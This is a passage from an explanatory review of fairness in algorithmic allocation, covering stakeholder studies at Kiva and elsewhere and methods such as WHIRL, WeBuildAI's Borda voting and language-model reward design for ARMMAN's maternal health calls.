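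1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) loans.

If lenders relend everything they get back, the money for one loan eventually funds about 28 loans at Kiva's overall repayment rate of 96.4 per cent, but only 10 at a rate of 90 per cent. Each of the riskier loans would then have to do nearly three times as much good to make up the difference. If lenders relend only half of what they get back, the totals are about 1.9 and 1.8 loans, and each riskier loan has to do only about 6 per cent more good. Part of this disagreement is therefore about how lenders behave, and Kiva could settle that part from its records.

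Nobody can determine from records how much weight lenders' preferences deserve. Some lenders will not fund a beauty salon because it doesn't feel important to them, and loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia take longer to fund than loans in Africa. Kiva may reinforce these patterns if it recommends whatever lenders already like, but if it pushes unpopular loans too hard, lenders may leave, and there will be less money for everybody. One employee wondered whether intervening amounted to "playing God". Another said, "We're responsible for who gets funded and who doesn't," and rejected the idea that Kiva is merely a marketplace, since its staff write the rules and the algorithm.

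Explaining the recommendations might ease this conflict. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), researchers asked people to imagine a version of Kiva that took fairness into account and to say what explanations would help them. According to Smith and colleagues, people liked a short on-screen note because it let them decide whether to act on fairness without feeling manipulated by the site. But a lender can read the note and still choose the same borrower.

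### From disagreements to indicators

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues found that many of the staff's concerns were not about who gets the money. The researchers therefore used organisational justice, a framework first developed to study how employers treat employees. Its three parts are distributive justice (whether outcomes are fair), procedural justice (whether decisions are made fairly) and interactional justice (whether people are treated respectfully and given clear information).

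Nine Kiva employees from five departments took part in three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025. They planned search results for a new lender and a personalised email for an existing one, trying to be as fair as possible to either borrowers or lenders. For each task they listed everything that mattered, picked the three most important factors and discussed how to weigh them. The researchers then used the discussions to propose indicators that Kiva could monitor.

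| Part of organisational justice | Conflict that staff described | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Measured results against people's sense of whether they were fairly treated | Funding rates by type of borrower, loan and region; risk to the lender compared with benefit to the borrower |
| Procedural | Kiva choosing which loans to promote against lenders choosing for themselves | Share of users who search for loans and share who rely on recommendations |
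| Interactional | Emotional appeal against bias; useful background against too much information | Features of borrowers' photographs, such as the emotion they convey; depth of information given to lenders |

Photographs show why staff wanted more than a comparison of funding rates. They help lenders to see borrowers as people, but one employee guessed that lenders would favour a large, clear picture of a smiling face. In the earlier interviews, another employee had pointed out that people in some cultures are less likely to smile in pictures. A check by gender could miss such a preference. Kiva could test the guess by recording the features of photographs and comparing them with funding.

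To achieve procedural justice, one employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls. This resembles calling women in order of enrolment, except that the scarce resource is lenders' attention. Another proposed asking lenders, when they arrive at the site, whether they want to choose loans themselves or have Kiva choose. That would respect lenders' autonomy, but it would not help a borrower whom neither the lenders nor Kiva favoured.

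Each workshop agreed on three main indicators. The most popular were the number of lenders who return to lend again and the funding rates of loans close to their deadline or target. The number of returning lenders is a surprising measure of fairness. Staff reasoned that more lending would eventually help more borrowers, and the total number helped would probably rise. But if returning lenders keep choosing the kinds of borrower who already attract money quickly, the indicator will improve while other borrowers gain nothing.

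Staff found it much harder to combine the indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant suggested giving each indicator a weight and adjusting it by experiment, but Kiva would still need a measure of success to tell whether an adjustment had helped. The indicators also have no targets. If more lenders do their own searches, they may be exercising their autonomy, or the recommendations may be poor.

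The researchers did not expect the indicators to produce complete agreement. They plan to display the indicators on a dashboard that staff from different departments can use to discuss what to change. This is a sensible use, and it could reveal problems that no single team would notice. But an algorithm could not use the indicators as its objective until somebody had decided how much each one should count.

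### When people choose between algorithms

Kiva's staff had a professional interest in the system they were discussing. Experiments can test whether people agree more readily when they have no stake in the result and all see the same options. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, a study led from Oxford, Webb, Davoust and colleagues collected 106 responses from postgraduate students and working professionals, 72 through an online questionnaire and 34 in focus groups in Austria and Britain.

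Participants had to assign 48 invented computer science students to 48 places on optional courses. Each student had rated every course from 1 (very unhappy to get it) to 7 (very happy). Participants saw charts of the likely results of five algorithms and picked the ones they liked most and least.

| Algorithm | Does it protect the least satisfied student? | Do good grades help? |
|---|---|---|
| Students choose in order of their grades | No | Strongly |
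| Highest total satisfaction | No | No |
| Maximin | Yes | No |
| Highest total, weighted by grades | No | Somewhat |
| Maximin first, then highest total weighted by grades | Yes | Somewhat |

Maximin here protects the worst-off individual rather than the worst-off group. If three students rate their courses 7, 7 and 2 under one allocation and 5, 5 and 5 under another, maximin selects the second, although its total is lower.

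Participants could name more than one favourite. Across this task and a similar one about medical students, the two maximin algorithms received 77 per cent of the choices, and the two that maximise a total received 17 per cent. This is unusually broad support for a formal criterion from people who do not design algorithms. But protecting the least satisfied student takes little away from the others in a problem like this, where everybody gets a place. In some of the simulated health programmes described earlier, maximin spent much of the budget on people who barely responded to help, and participants might have liked it less in those cases.

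Participants were about evenly divided on whether grades should count. Many changed their minds when the task was to assign medical students to specialisms such as oncology, which would largely determine the students' careers. More participants then wanted to give priority to students with high grades, although a few moved the other way. Support for maximin did not clearly change.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, found less agreement about the more sensitive decision of which reports of child abuse to investigate. They interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. Each spent about 90 minutes examining an algorithm that classed reports as high or low risk, using invented cases based on records from Allegheny County. The county's hotline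 staff have used a similar tool since 2016 to help them make this decision.

The researchers asked about three criteria for each of five characteristics, including family race and the child's age. The figures are the percentages of answers in which respondents called a criterion appropriate.

| Criterion | Support |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is equally accurate for high-risk and low-risk cases in each group (equalised odds) | 66.7% |
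| Each group has the same share of cases classed as high-risk | 43.3% |
| The algorithm ignores the characteristic | 41.7% |

Support for equalised odds was also conditional. Many participants did not want to make the algorithm less accurate for one group just to match another. The 12 participants compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child in each pair should have priority. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. At least ten agreed on five of the pairs. When the children differed only in age, six participants gave priority to the younger child and five treated the cases equally.

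With 12 participants, the percentages are a poor guide to what social workers or parents think in general. But they show that people can disagree about individual cases even when they have the same information, and that people who support a criterion in principle may not accept its drawbacks.

### What is being shared, and who is choosing

In a larger study, *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), Hannan, Chen and Joseph tested how judgements depend on the kind of help and on the person judging. They recruited 747 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant made ten choices between two invented people. The researchers used conjoint analysis, which meant randomly varying eight of the invented people's characteristics, including age, race, criminal history and upbringing, to estimate the effect of each.

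Each participant allocated either housing, help with college fees, relief from mild Covid pain, or a life-saving Covid treatment. Seventy-year-olds were more likely than younger people to get housing or pain relief, and less likely to get help with fees or the life-saving treatment. They received help with fees in about 40 per cent of their comparisons, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. A rule learned from choices about housing would therefore give the wrong answers for the life-saving treatment. These differences are much as Elster's idea of local justice would predict.

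The participants' answers also differed by party. Democrats gave almost 10 per cent more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans about 5 per cent more to fellow Republicans. Democrats also favoured people who had grown up poor over people from upper-class families by almost 10 per cent, while Republicans showed no significant preference. Since 58 per cent of the participants were Democrats or leaned that way, an algorithm trained on everyone's answers would lean towards the Democrats' view, and a sample with a different political mix could produce a different algorithm.

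Participants agreed on some points. Whatever the service, they favoured people with children and people without a criminal record, and they mostly ignored race when a profile stated it. But Hannan and colleagues point out that racial inequality in American criminal justice means that using criminal history can indirectly introduce racial bias. A housing authority that adopted the participants' preference for people without a record could therefore disadvantage Black applicants, even though participants did not intend this. In a poster about the study, Hannan and colleagues warned against treating people's perceptions of fairness as a solution for building fair models.

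### How the question changes the answer

Hannan and colleagues also varied the wording. They asked some participants which choice was "most fair" and others whom they would choose. Some participants had to give a service, and others had to take it away. These changes made a significant difference in only three of eight tests, all involving help with fees or pain relief, and had no significant effect when housing or a life was at stake.

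Participants were generally good at identifying which characteristics had influenced their choices, but health was an exception. Those who allocated the life-saving treatment said they had relied strongly on health, but it had much less effect on their choices. Asking stakeholders to state a rule may therefore sometimes give an organisation a different answer from asking them to decide cases.

Questions about formal criteria are easier to misunderstand. Some of Cheng and colleagues' interviewees thought the question was whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair. Others thought it was whether equal rates were necessary, or whether somebody should force the algorithm to produce them. A person who hoped for equal rates but opposed imposing them could answer "no", and so could somebody who thought rates were irrelevant. The low support for equal rates in that study therefore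 combines several opinions.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave people more freedom to define fairness. They recruited 30 people without expertise in AI, most in their twenties and thirties, to assess an algorithm that rated loan applicants' credit as good or bad. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the characteristics that mattered, matched each with a measure of fairness, and decided how large a departure from perfect fairness they would accept.

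The analysis covers 26 people. The researchers left out four others because they were not judging outcomes. These four cared mainly that the algorithm should use the right information to judge whether a person could repay, so some people evidently don't think of fairness as comparing outcomes.

The remaining participants chose about six characteristics each. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, but 15 chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Researchers studying the same data usually check only age, gender and sometimes foreign-worker status, so they would miss the concern about telephone numbers. The participants also tended to be stricter than experts, who often allow departures of 10 or 20 per cent. For several common combinations of characteristic and measure, participants accepted about 3 to 6 per cent on average.

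"Counterfactual fairness" was the most popular measure, with 31 of 128 selections. It requires that a person's rating stay the same if one characteristic changes and nothing else does. Participants designed their own measures 28 times, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, under which each group receives good ratings at the same rate. But a bank can give a good rating to everyone who deserves one, so this does not mean that participants would reject allocation parity for scarce homes or health workers' calls.

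In Luo and colleagues' study, 20 of the 26 participants used different measures for different characteristics, and ten changed their order of priority during the session, although most of these changes were small. But in Cheng and colleagues' study of child maltreatment, people gave the same answer for an average of 4.4 of the five characteristics. The two groups may have thought differently, but the studies' methods are at least as likely to explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues asked for a yes or no on three criteria, while Luo and colleagues offered eight measures and the option of inventing another.

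### Who speaks for beneficiaries?

None of these studies asked people who were waiting for help. At Kiva, staff represented borrowers and lenders. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that language, distance and ethical concerns made it hard to include borrowers. Moreover, the people with the most to lose from an unfair recommendation may be future borrowers, whom nobody can yet identify.

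The experiments also relied on substitutes for the people affected. Postgraduates and professionals judged the allocation of undergraduate courses. Cheng and colleagues recruited parents through social media and parents' groups, without seeking out families an agency had investigated. Luo and colleagues came closer, since 14 of their 30 recruits had applied for a loan. The earlier interviews with unhoused people about a county's housing tool show that researchers can reach beneficiaries directly.

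The gap is larger outside rich countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of what people consider fair in algorithms. Twenty-three took place in the United States, and none of those that named a single country took place in India or Africa. Criminal justice was the most common subject, with 11 studies. We can therefore learn little from this research about what an expectant mother in Mumbai or a farmer beside a Ugandan park would consider fair.

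The partner organisation often speaks for beneficiaries, but it may have little influence itself. The 16 people Lin and colleagues interviewed had contributed ideas and a great deal of work to their projects, yet the goals of funders and technology teams often came first. Many still valued projects that had fallen short of what they wanted, so a team that asks its partner whether a project was worthwhile may hear "yes" even if the partner's original goal was dropped.

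The interviewees wanted technology teams to involve them before choosing a project, share leadership with them throughout, and invest in the skills of the people who would use the system. These changes would give the organisation more say, but not necessarily its beneficiaries. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that staff in such organisations may have reasons to put their leaders' and AI developers' values ahead of the community's. Kiva, for example, has to keep its lenders, which is probably why the number of lenders who return became a popular measure of fairness.

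Some more recent partnerships have been better. By 2026, the researchers studying Kiva had worked with it for about five years. Kiva's staff helped to design the research, and its leaders influenced the format of the workshops. In Los Angeles, people who had been homeless made up most of the board that advised on the new housing questionnaire. This gave beneficiaries a direct part in the work, which Kiva's borrowers still lack. These examples show that closer collaboration is possible, but not that it has become common.

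### Is there a single stakeholder view?

People come close to agreeing on some questions. Most people in the Oxford study wanted to protect whoever would do worst, and everyone in the child maltreatment study put the more serious allegation first. An organisation could reasonably write preferences like these into an algorithm if it checked their effects. The shared preference for people without criminal records shows why agreement alone is not enough reason to adopt a rule.

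Most disagreements arose when two things people valued conflicted, such as a loan's benefit and its risk, or a student's wishes and her grades. More discussion may not resolve these conflicts. Long discussions in the Oxford study's focus groups brought out the reasons for people's choices but did not move them towards a consensus.

Consulting one representative from each group of stakeholders would also not be enough. Cheng and colleagues saw no difference in the pattern of answers between parents and social-work students, so people disagreed within both groups. Two parents might give an organisation opposite advice, and it would have no basis for treating either opinion as the view of parents in general.

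An average of stakeholders' views can also misrepresent all of them. If half want grades to count heavily and half want them not to count at all, a moderate weight is nobody's first choice. It may still be a good compromise, and voting methods offer other ways to reach one. But the organisation would be choosing the compromise, so it should explain the choice as its own rather than attribute it to stakeholders as a whole.

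## How can stakeholders' judgements be built into the algorithm?

An organisation that has settled on a priority, such as calling poorer women first, still has to express it in a form that an algorithm can use. Staff can divide the budget between groups, correct the algorithm's past choices, compare pairs of cases, or write an instruction in ordinary language. Almost all tests of these methods have used simulations or old records. Some tests used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in place of the stakeholders.

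### Setting a budget for each group

At a minimum, stakeholders can supply a list of the groups that matter and a rule for how evenly the programme should serve them. The algorithm then divides the calls between the groups, as Killian and colleagues' methods do for maximin and Nash welfare. They tested these methods assuming that the planner knew how each person would respond to a call. Real programmes have to estimate these responses, and errors in the estimates can make a fair rule produce an unfair allocation.

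Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, make the division of the budget part of the training, rather than dividing it after the predictions are made, as is usual. They use decision-focused learning, the method from ARMMAN's later trial, and count a prediction as good if it leads to a good and fair allocation.

An invented example shows why this can matter. Groups A and B each contain 100 women, and without calls 50 women in A and 40 in B would listen. The charity can make 100 calls, each adding 0.2 listeners in either group, and it wants both groups to end up with the same number of listeners. It can choose between two prediction models.

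| | Predicted listeners without calls (A, B) | Average error | Calls (A, B) | Actual listeners (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 50, 40 | 0 | 25, 75 | 55, 55 |
| Model 1 | 50, 48 | 4 | 45, 55 | 59, 51 |
| Model 2 | 56, 46 | 6 | 25, 75 | 55, 55 |

Ordinary training would favour Model 1, because its predictions are closer to the truth. But Model 1 makes group B look better off than it is, so B gets too few calls. Model 2 makes both groups look better off than they are by the same amount, so the calls are still divided correctly.

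Verma and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on large real-world datasets. Including fairness in the training greatly improved equity and reduced total benefit only slightly. These tests on data don't show what would happen in a running programme.

### Learning rewards from corrected decisions

Staff who couldn't write a formula may still see that the calls are going to the wrong women. Researchers who interviewed people at ARMMAN learned that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers with very different risks of pregnancy complications. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, WHIRL, that changes the reward for each woman's listening to fit the staff's corrections. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's decisions to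 the rewards that would explain them.

ARMMAN describes a woman's risk by giving her a point for each of three disadvantages:

risk score = (education below a threshold) + (income below a threshold) + (no phone of her own).

The score runs from 0 to 3, and ARMMAN sets the thresholds. The charity had found that the score correlates strongly with later health outcomes.

The method has four steps.

1. A manager looks at a summary of who received calls over the past ten weeks and gives a general instruction, such as "move calls from women with scores of 0 and 1 to women with scores of 2 and 3".
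2. A program rewrites the record of those weeks to match. It takes calls from low-risk women and gives them to high-risk women whom it picks at random. By doing this many times, it produces many versions of what the manager might have chosen.
3. The algorithm searches for rewards that would have made the rewritten record likely. It starts with every reward at zero and adjusts them a little at a time.
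4. A simulation of the next ten weeks shows the manager who would gain and lose under the new rewards. The manager can approve them or give another instruction.

In the third step, the algorithm looks for the rewards R that maximise

Σ log P(aᵢₜ | states in week t, R),

where aᵢₜ records whether woman i got a call in week t of the rewritten record. The ordinary Whittle ranking gives each woman either a call or no call, so the researchers use a softened version that gives her a probability of one. Each woman can end up with her own rewards for listening and not listening.

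Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL with records from the algorithm's group in ARMMAN's 2021 study. The charity does not call women who already listen often, so only 2,127 of the group's 7,668 women were eligible for the 71 calls available each week. Most of the calls had gone to women with scores of 0 or 1. This does not necessarily conflict with the later SAHELI audit, because most eligible women also had those scores.

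In the simulation, calls shifted strongly towards women with scores of 2 and 3, and those women listened to more messages. Women with low scores got fewer calls and listened less. (The paper lists groups 1 and 2 as losing out, but it also reports a gain for group 2, so the groups that lost out were presumably 0 and 1.) ARMMAN believed that mothers at higher risk have more to gain from the calls, while mothers at lower risk have other resources and people to rely on.

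The researchers also tried writing the rewards by hand. They gave low-risk women a reward of 0.3 whether or not they listened, so that calling one of them could not increase the reward, and kept the usual 0 and 1 for high-risk women. Of the 597 high-risk women, 388 then had no chance of getting a call, compared with 7 under the rewards that WHIRL learned. The handmade rewards favoured high-risk women, but the algorithm still ranked those women by how much a call would achieve.

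The learned rewards probably spread the calls better because the program picked high-risk women at random when it rewrote the record. To reproduce that random choice, the rewards have to offset differences in how women respond to calls. For example, a week of Chitra's listening would have to count nearly seven times as much as a week of Asha's for the two women to have the same Whittle index. That number mainly reflects how seldom a call works for Chitra, so a manager would be wrong to read it as a statement of values.

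Jain and colleagues tried several other instructions, and the table gives the simulated effect on the women each one favoured.

| Women favoured | Change in their calls | Change in their listening |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk women, moving at most 30 calls a week | +18% | +0.3% |
| Those who do not speak Marathi | +16% | +0.4% |
| Less educated women | +25% | +0.4% |
| Women without a phone of their own | +54% | +1% |
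| Women for whom a call makes the most difference | +260% | +11% |

A single instruction produced the results for less educated women and for women without their own phone. Giving more calls to disadvantaged women barely changed how much they listened, partly because 71 calls a week can't do much for thousands of women. The risk score also counts the lack of a phone as a sign of need, and a woman who depends on her husband's phone may be especially hard to help by phone. The case for this priority therefore depends on ARMMAN's belief that each extra message does more for the health of a high-risk mother. The simulation didn't measure that effect on health.

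WHIRL can handle a programme of realistic size. In a separate test, two older methods of inverse reinforcement learning became unusable with more than six people, while WHIRL came close to the expert's policy for 200 people from three records. The researchers wrote that more work was needed before deployment, including tests with managers in other Indian states, who may have different priorities.

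### Comparing cases and voting

A manager's correction represents one person's judgement. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) wanted an algorithm that would represent several groups. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to recipient organisations, such as pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers chose the recipient for each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations.

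Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas. Sending it to the neediest recipient means longer drives. The researchers asked 23 participants, including the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, to judge this trade-off.

Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in such things as travel time, local poverty, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. From these choices, a program learned a personal scoring formula,

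score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where the x's describe a possible recipient and the b's are the weights that best explain the participant's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and realised while writing rules that size should not matter. The researchers then showed participants both of their models without saying which was which. Ten preferred the one that the program had learned from their choices, and five preferred the rules they had written.

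When a new donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With m possible recipients, the one ranked first earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero. All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent.

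Suppose three organisations could receive a donation. Northside is poor and far away, Hilltop is fairly poor and closer, and Elm is well off and next door to the donor. To keep the sums short, the example assumes that everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Northside | Hilltop | Elm |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Hilltop | Northside | Elm |
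| Volunteers | 19 | Hilltop | Elm | Northside |
| Donors | 11 | Elm | Northside | Hilltop |

A first place is worth two points per vote and a second place one, so the totals are

Northside: 46 × 2 + 24 × 1 + 11 × 1 = 127

Hilltop: 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 = 132

Elm: 19 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 41.

Hilltop gets the food. But if Elm closes for the day and drops off the list, Northside beats Hilltop by 57 votes to 43. Elm had no chance of winning, yet including it changes which of the other two gets the food. A charity that uses the Borda rule therefore needs a clear policy on which organisations go on the list.

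The system shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked recipients, with their scores and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the decision. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. The researchers built the tool into the charity's records system, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop.

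The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them because, Lee and colleagues explain, the charity had no contact details for them and they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on people who volunteered for the study. The votes therefore more clearly represent the people who run the service than the people who need it.

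Rachel Freedman and colleagues used comparisons in a more limited way for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. Members of the public suggested which facts about patients should count, then chose which of two invented patients should get a kidney. The researchers turned these choices into a weight for each type of patient. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the weights only to choose between plans that achieve it. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little, but the order in which they ranked the types of patient had a large effect on who received a kidney.

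Officials may not have time to answer dozens of questions. For choices such as how to allocate housing, Phebe Vayanos and colleagues designed a method that asks a moderate number of questions and accounts for the remaining uncertainty about officials' preferences. Suppose an official's answers fit two sets of preferences. Policy X would score 8 under one and 3 under the other, while policy Y would score 6 and 5. A cautious version of the method recommends Y because its worst score is higher. The researchers tested this method on records too, using homelessness data.

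### Writing an instruction in ordinary language

A health worker might find it easier to write "prioritise older mothers" than to correct records or compare dozens of cases. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that accepts such commands. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the command and a list of the details recorded about each woman, and writes two possible reward formulas as code. The system works out a calling policy for each formula, simulates it, and tallies how much of the listening came from each age, income and education group. Gemini then picks the formula whose results best fit the command and uses it as an example when writing the next pair.

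The researchers tested 16 commands in a simulation that used data from 7,668 women in ARMMAN's programme. For each command they wrote what they considered the correct formula and calculated

score = (R − R_random) / (R_correct − R_random),

where R is the reward that a policy earns under the correct formula. Calling women at random scores 0, and a policy trained on the correct formula scores 1.

| Reward formula | Average score |
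|---|---|
| ARMMAN's usual reward, which ignores the command | 0.57 |
| Gemini's formula without the simulation results | 0.87 |
| Gemini's formula after seeing the simulation results | 0.93 |

With the simulation results, the system scored at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 commands. This is good performance, although a policy that ignored the command still scored a fairly high 0.57.

A vague command can produce a formula that leaves out some of the people it was meant to cover. In one example, the command concerned "technically challenged" mothers, meaning women who used a husband's or family member's phone. Gemini's first formula favoured women who could not read, used a husband's phone or preferred evening calls. After Gemini received the simulation results, its revised formula favoured women who used a husband's phone and had joined through certain organisations, which left out everyone who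 shared a family phone. Behari and colleagues concluded that such cases may need more guidance from a person.

Even a clear command to favour a group leaves open how strongly to favour it. When the command was to favour older women, the researchers' formula gave a week of listening a value of 2.1 for women in the oldest age group and 0.1 for other women, a ratio of 21 to 1. In their example, Gemini's final formula gave it a value of 1.2 for the oldest group and 1 for the others. A manager could reasonably have meant either ratio, or anything in between.

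*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that when a command had two priorities, the earlier system sometimes served one group and neglected the other. In some cases it chose a formula that was worse for both groups than another it had already written. It could also affect people the command did not mention. For instance, a command to prioritise women with low incomes reduced listening among highly educated women.

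One remedy is to let the language model write the formulas but not choose between them. It writes 20, and a separate program scores each one on each priority. The user then decides how to combine the scores. Suppose one formula raises listening by 20 per cent among older women and 2 per cent among less educated women, while another raises it by 9 per cent in both groups. Adding the scores selects the first formula. Maximin, which picks the formula with the highest minimum score, selects the second. The user can also have the program lower a formula's score for side effects on other groups.

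The researchers compared the two systems on 18 commands in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. The women's details came from ARMMAN, but the effects of the calls were invented. In the table, "side effects" measures how far listening shifted between groups the command did not mention, with 0 meaning no shift.

| System and instruction | Total change in listening for favoured groups | Side effects |
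|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, priorities only | +6.8% | 0.30 |
| Earlier system, also told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| New system, priorities only | +13.1% | 0.32 |
| New system, also told to avoid side effects | +15.4% | 0.10 |

Telling the earlier system to avoid side effects eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups and hardly reduced the side effects. The new system did much better on both, which is good evidence that the language model should not make the final choice.

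The largest commercial models can also be expensive for charities to run and may require them to send sensitive data to another company. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to write reward formulas instead. In their simulation, the best version of this model earned a reward of 5,797 under the correct formulas, compared with 5,465 for the same model with standard training and 6,073 for the earlier system with a newer version of Gemini. The time the small model takes to write a formula does not depend on the number of women in the programme, because it does not need to run new simulations for each command.

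But the training examples came from another language model, because asking people would have cost too much. The model compared 9,500 pairs of formulas, covering 190 commands, and picked one from each pair. These choices seem to have been unreliable, since adding random errors to them improved the small model's results. The researchers suggest that the extra errors kept the small model from learning patterns that were not there.

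The small model also interpreted some commands oddly. When told to prefer young and elderly women, it also favoured women with little education, whom the command had not mentioned. After standard training, it did the same for women with low incomes. When told to prioritise midday calls, the version with standard training gave more weight to the 10:30 to 12:30 slot than to the 12:30 to 3:00 slot.

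Another system, *VORTEX* (2025), uses a language model to adjust an existing reward. Its public health test simulated 800 mothers and allowed 400 calls a week, enough for half of them. In the data that Jain and colleagues used, ARMMAN could call only about 3 per cent of mothers. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the method would treat people when most must go without.

### Does the result match what people meant?

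Of these studies, the one with 412 Food Rescue has the best evidence on this question, because the researchers asked the people whose judgements they had modelled. Participants inspected their own models, saw where the models disagreed with them, and tested them on 50 new pairs of recipients. They were generally confident that the model they chose represented their beliefs. But some of those beliefs had formed during the exercise. After writing their rules, thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their models.

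With WHIRL, a manager can judge a simulation of the results before any woman's calls change. This is useful because the algorithm does not follow instructions literally. ARMMAN's messages repeat some of their content, so the researchers tried a version that aimed for each woman to hear at least one message in any three weeks. The manager's instruction was to move calls to women whose last three weeks were 000, 100 or 010, where 1 is a week when she listened and 0 is a week when she did not. Calls to women with 110 also rose, although the instruction did not include them. Such a woman becomes 100 if she misses another message, so calling her early served the manager's purpose. In another case, the algorithm might make a change the manager did not want, and a summary of the simulation would reveal it only if it included the people affected.

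The studies of written commands provide weaker evidence. Behari and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared the results with formulas that researchers had written, so a high score means the system's output matched the researchers' interpretation of a command, and health workers might have meant something else. The commands were also in English, and Behari and colleagues note that tests in Indian languages are still needed.

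The most recent of these studies, from January 2026, goes further in replacing people. Ethiopia's health ministry is upgrading basic health posts to offer services such as care during childbirth, but it can't afford to upgrade them all. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute on a system that combines experts' written advice with a calculation of how many people would live within two hours' walk of an upgraded post.

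For the experiments, Gemini wrote 20 sentences of advice on behalf of four imaginary experts, with deliberate contradictions. It also wrote the formula that measured how well each plan followed the advice. Another version of Gemini then revised the plans. The revised plans followed the advice more closely, especially when the system gave Gemini feedback in words instead of numbers. But this mainly shows that one version of Gemini can improve plans' scores on a formula written by another. The researchers hoped to capture the things real officials know about roads, terrain and local politics that a language model would not.

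A fixed budget for each group avoids most of these problems because it needs no interpretation. If ARMMAN reserves 20 of its 71 weekly calls for women without schooling, staff can check by counting the calls those women received. But a budget can express only simple judgements. A rule that a distant pantry should come first unless it received food last week would be clumsy to express as a budget.

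### Does a formal guarantee survive?

In general, methods that let people express more of their judgement guarantee less about the result. WHIRL is proven to rewrite past records without favouring any woman within the groups the manager names, but there is no proof that a woman will have a chance of a call afterwards, and seven high-risk women still had no chance of one. The original system for written commands doesn't guarantee anything about who is called either.

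A fixed group budget guarantees help to the group, but individuals can still miss out, as Herlihy and colleagues pointed out about earlier ways of redistributing calls. Their own method, ProbFair, guarantees each person a minimum chance of being chosen, even if the predictions are wrong. The penalty that Singh and colleagues proposed gives weaker protection than either, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

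The Borda rule's guarantees concern the vote itself. An organisation can't lose because some participants' models rank it higher. If two sets of voters would each choose the same organisation, they will also choose it when they vote together. Neither property ensures that every pantry gets food. Patients would probably care more about the kidney exchange method's guarantee that the public's preferences can never reduce the number of transplants.

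In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from scoring errors. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, then the formula that the system chooses is worse than the best available one by at most a fraction

1 − α².

With α at 0.9, the loss is at most 19 per cent, but this limit applies only to the choice between formulas that the language model has already written. If all 20 misrepresent the command, even the best one the system can choose may be a poor match for it.

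Trabelsi and colleagues tackle the problem most directly, by limiting how far advice can reduce the number of people served. The system starts with a plan that aims only to serve as many people as possible. Gemini then suggests how many posts to upgrade in each district, changing at most two at a time. A second algorithm picks the sites one by one. For each, it compares the best site in the districts that Gemini suggested with the best site anywhere. For roughly the first α share of the sites, it accepts the suggested district only if that site would serve at least β times as many additional people as the best one. It chooses the rest within the suggested districts. The final plan is certain to serve at least a fraction

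1 − e^(−αβ)

of the largest number of people that any plan could serve. With β at 0.5, for example, a site that adds 6,000 people can replace one that adds 10,000, but a site that adds 4,000 can't. The next table keeps β at 1 and shows how the guarantee depends on α.

| α | Guaranteed share of the best possible coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |

These are worst cases, and actual plans should usually do much better. The researchers intend officials to set α and β, and expect different regions to choose different values. They report that every plan in their first experiment met the guarantee, but they had set α to 0, which makes the guarantee zero, so any plan would have met it. When they raised α in a second experiment, the plans generally served more people and followed the advice less. The guarantee also covers only the total number of people served,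 so a plan could meet it and still leave a whole district without an upgraded post.

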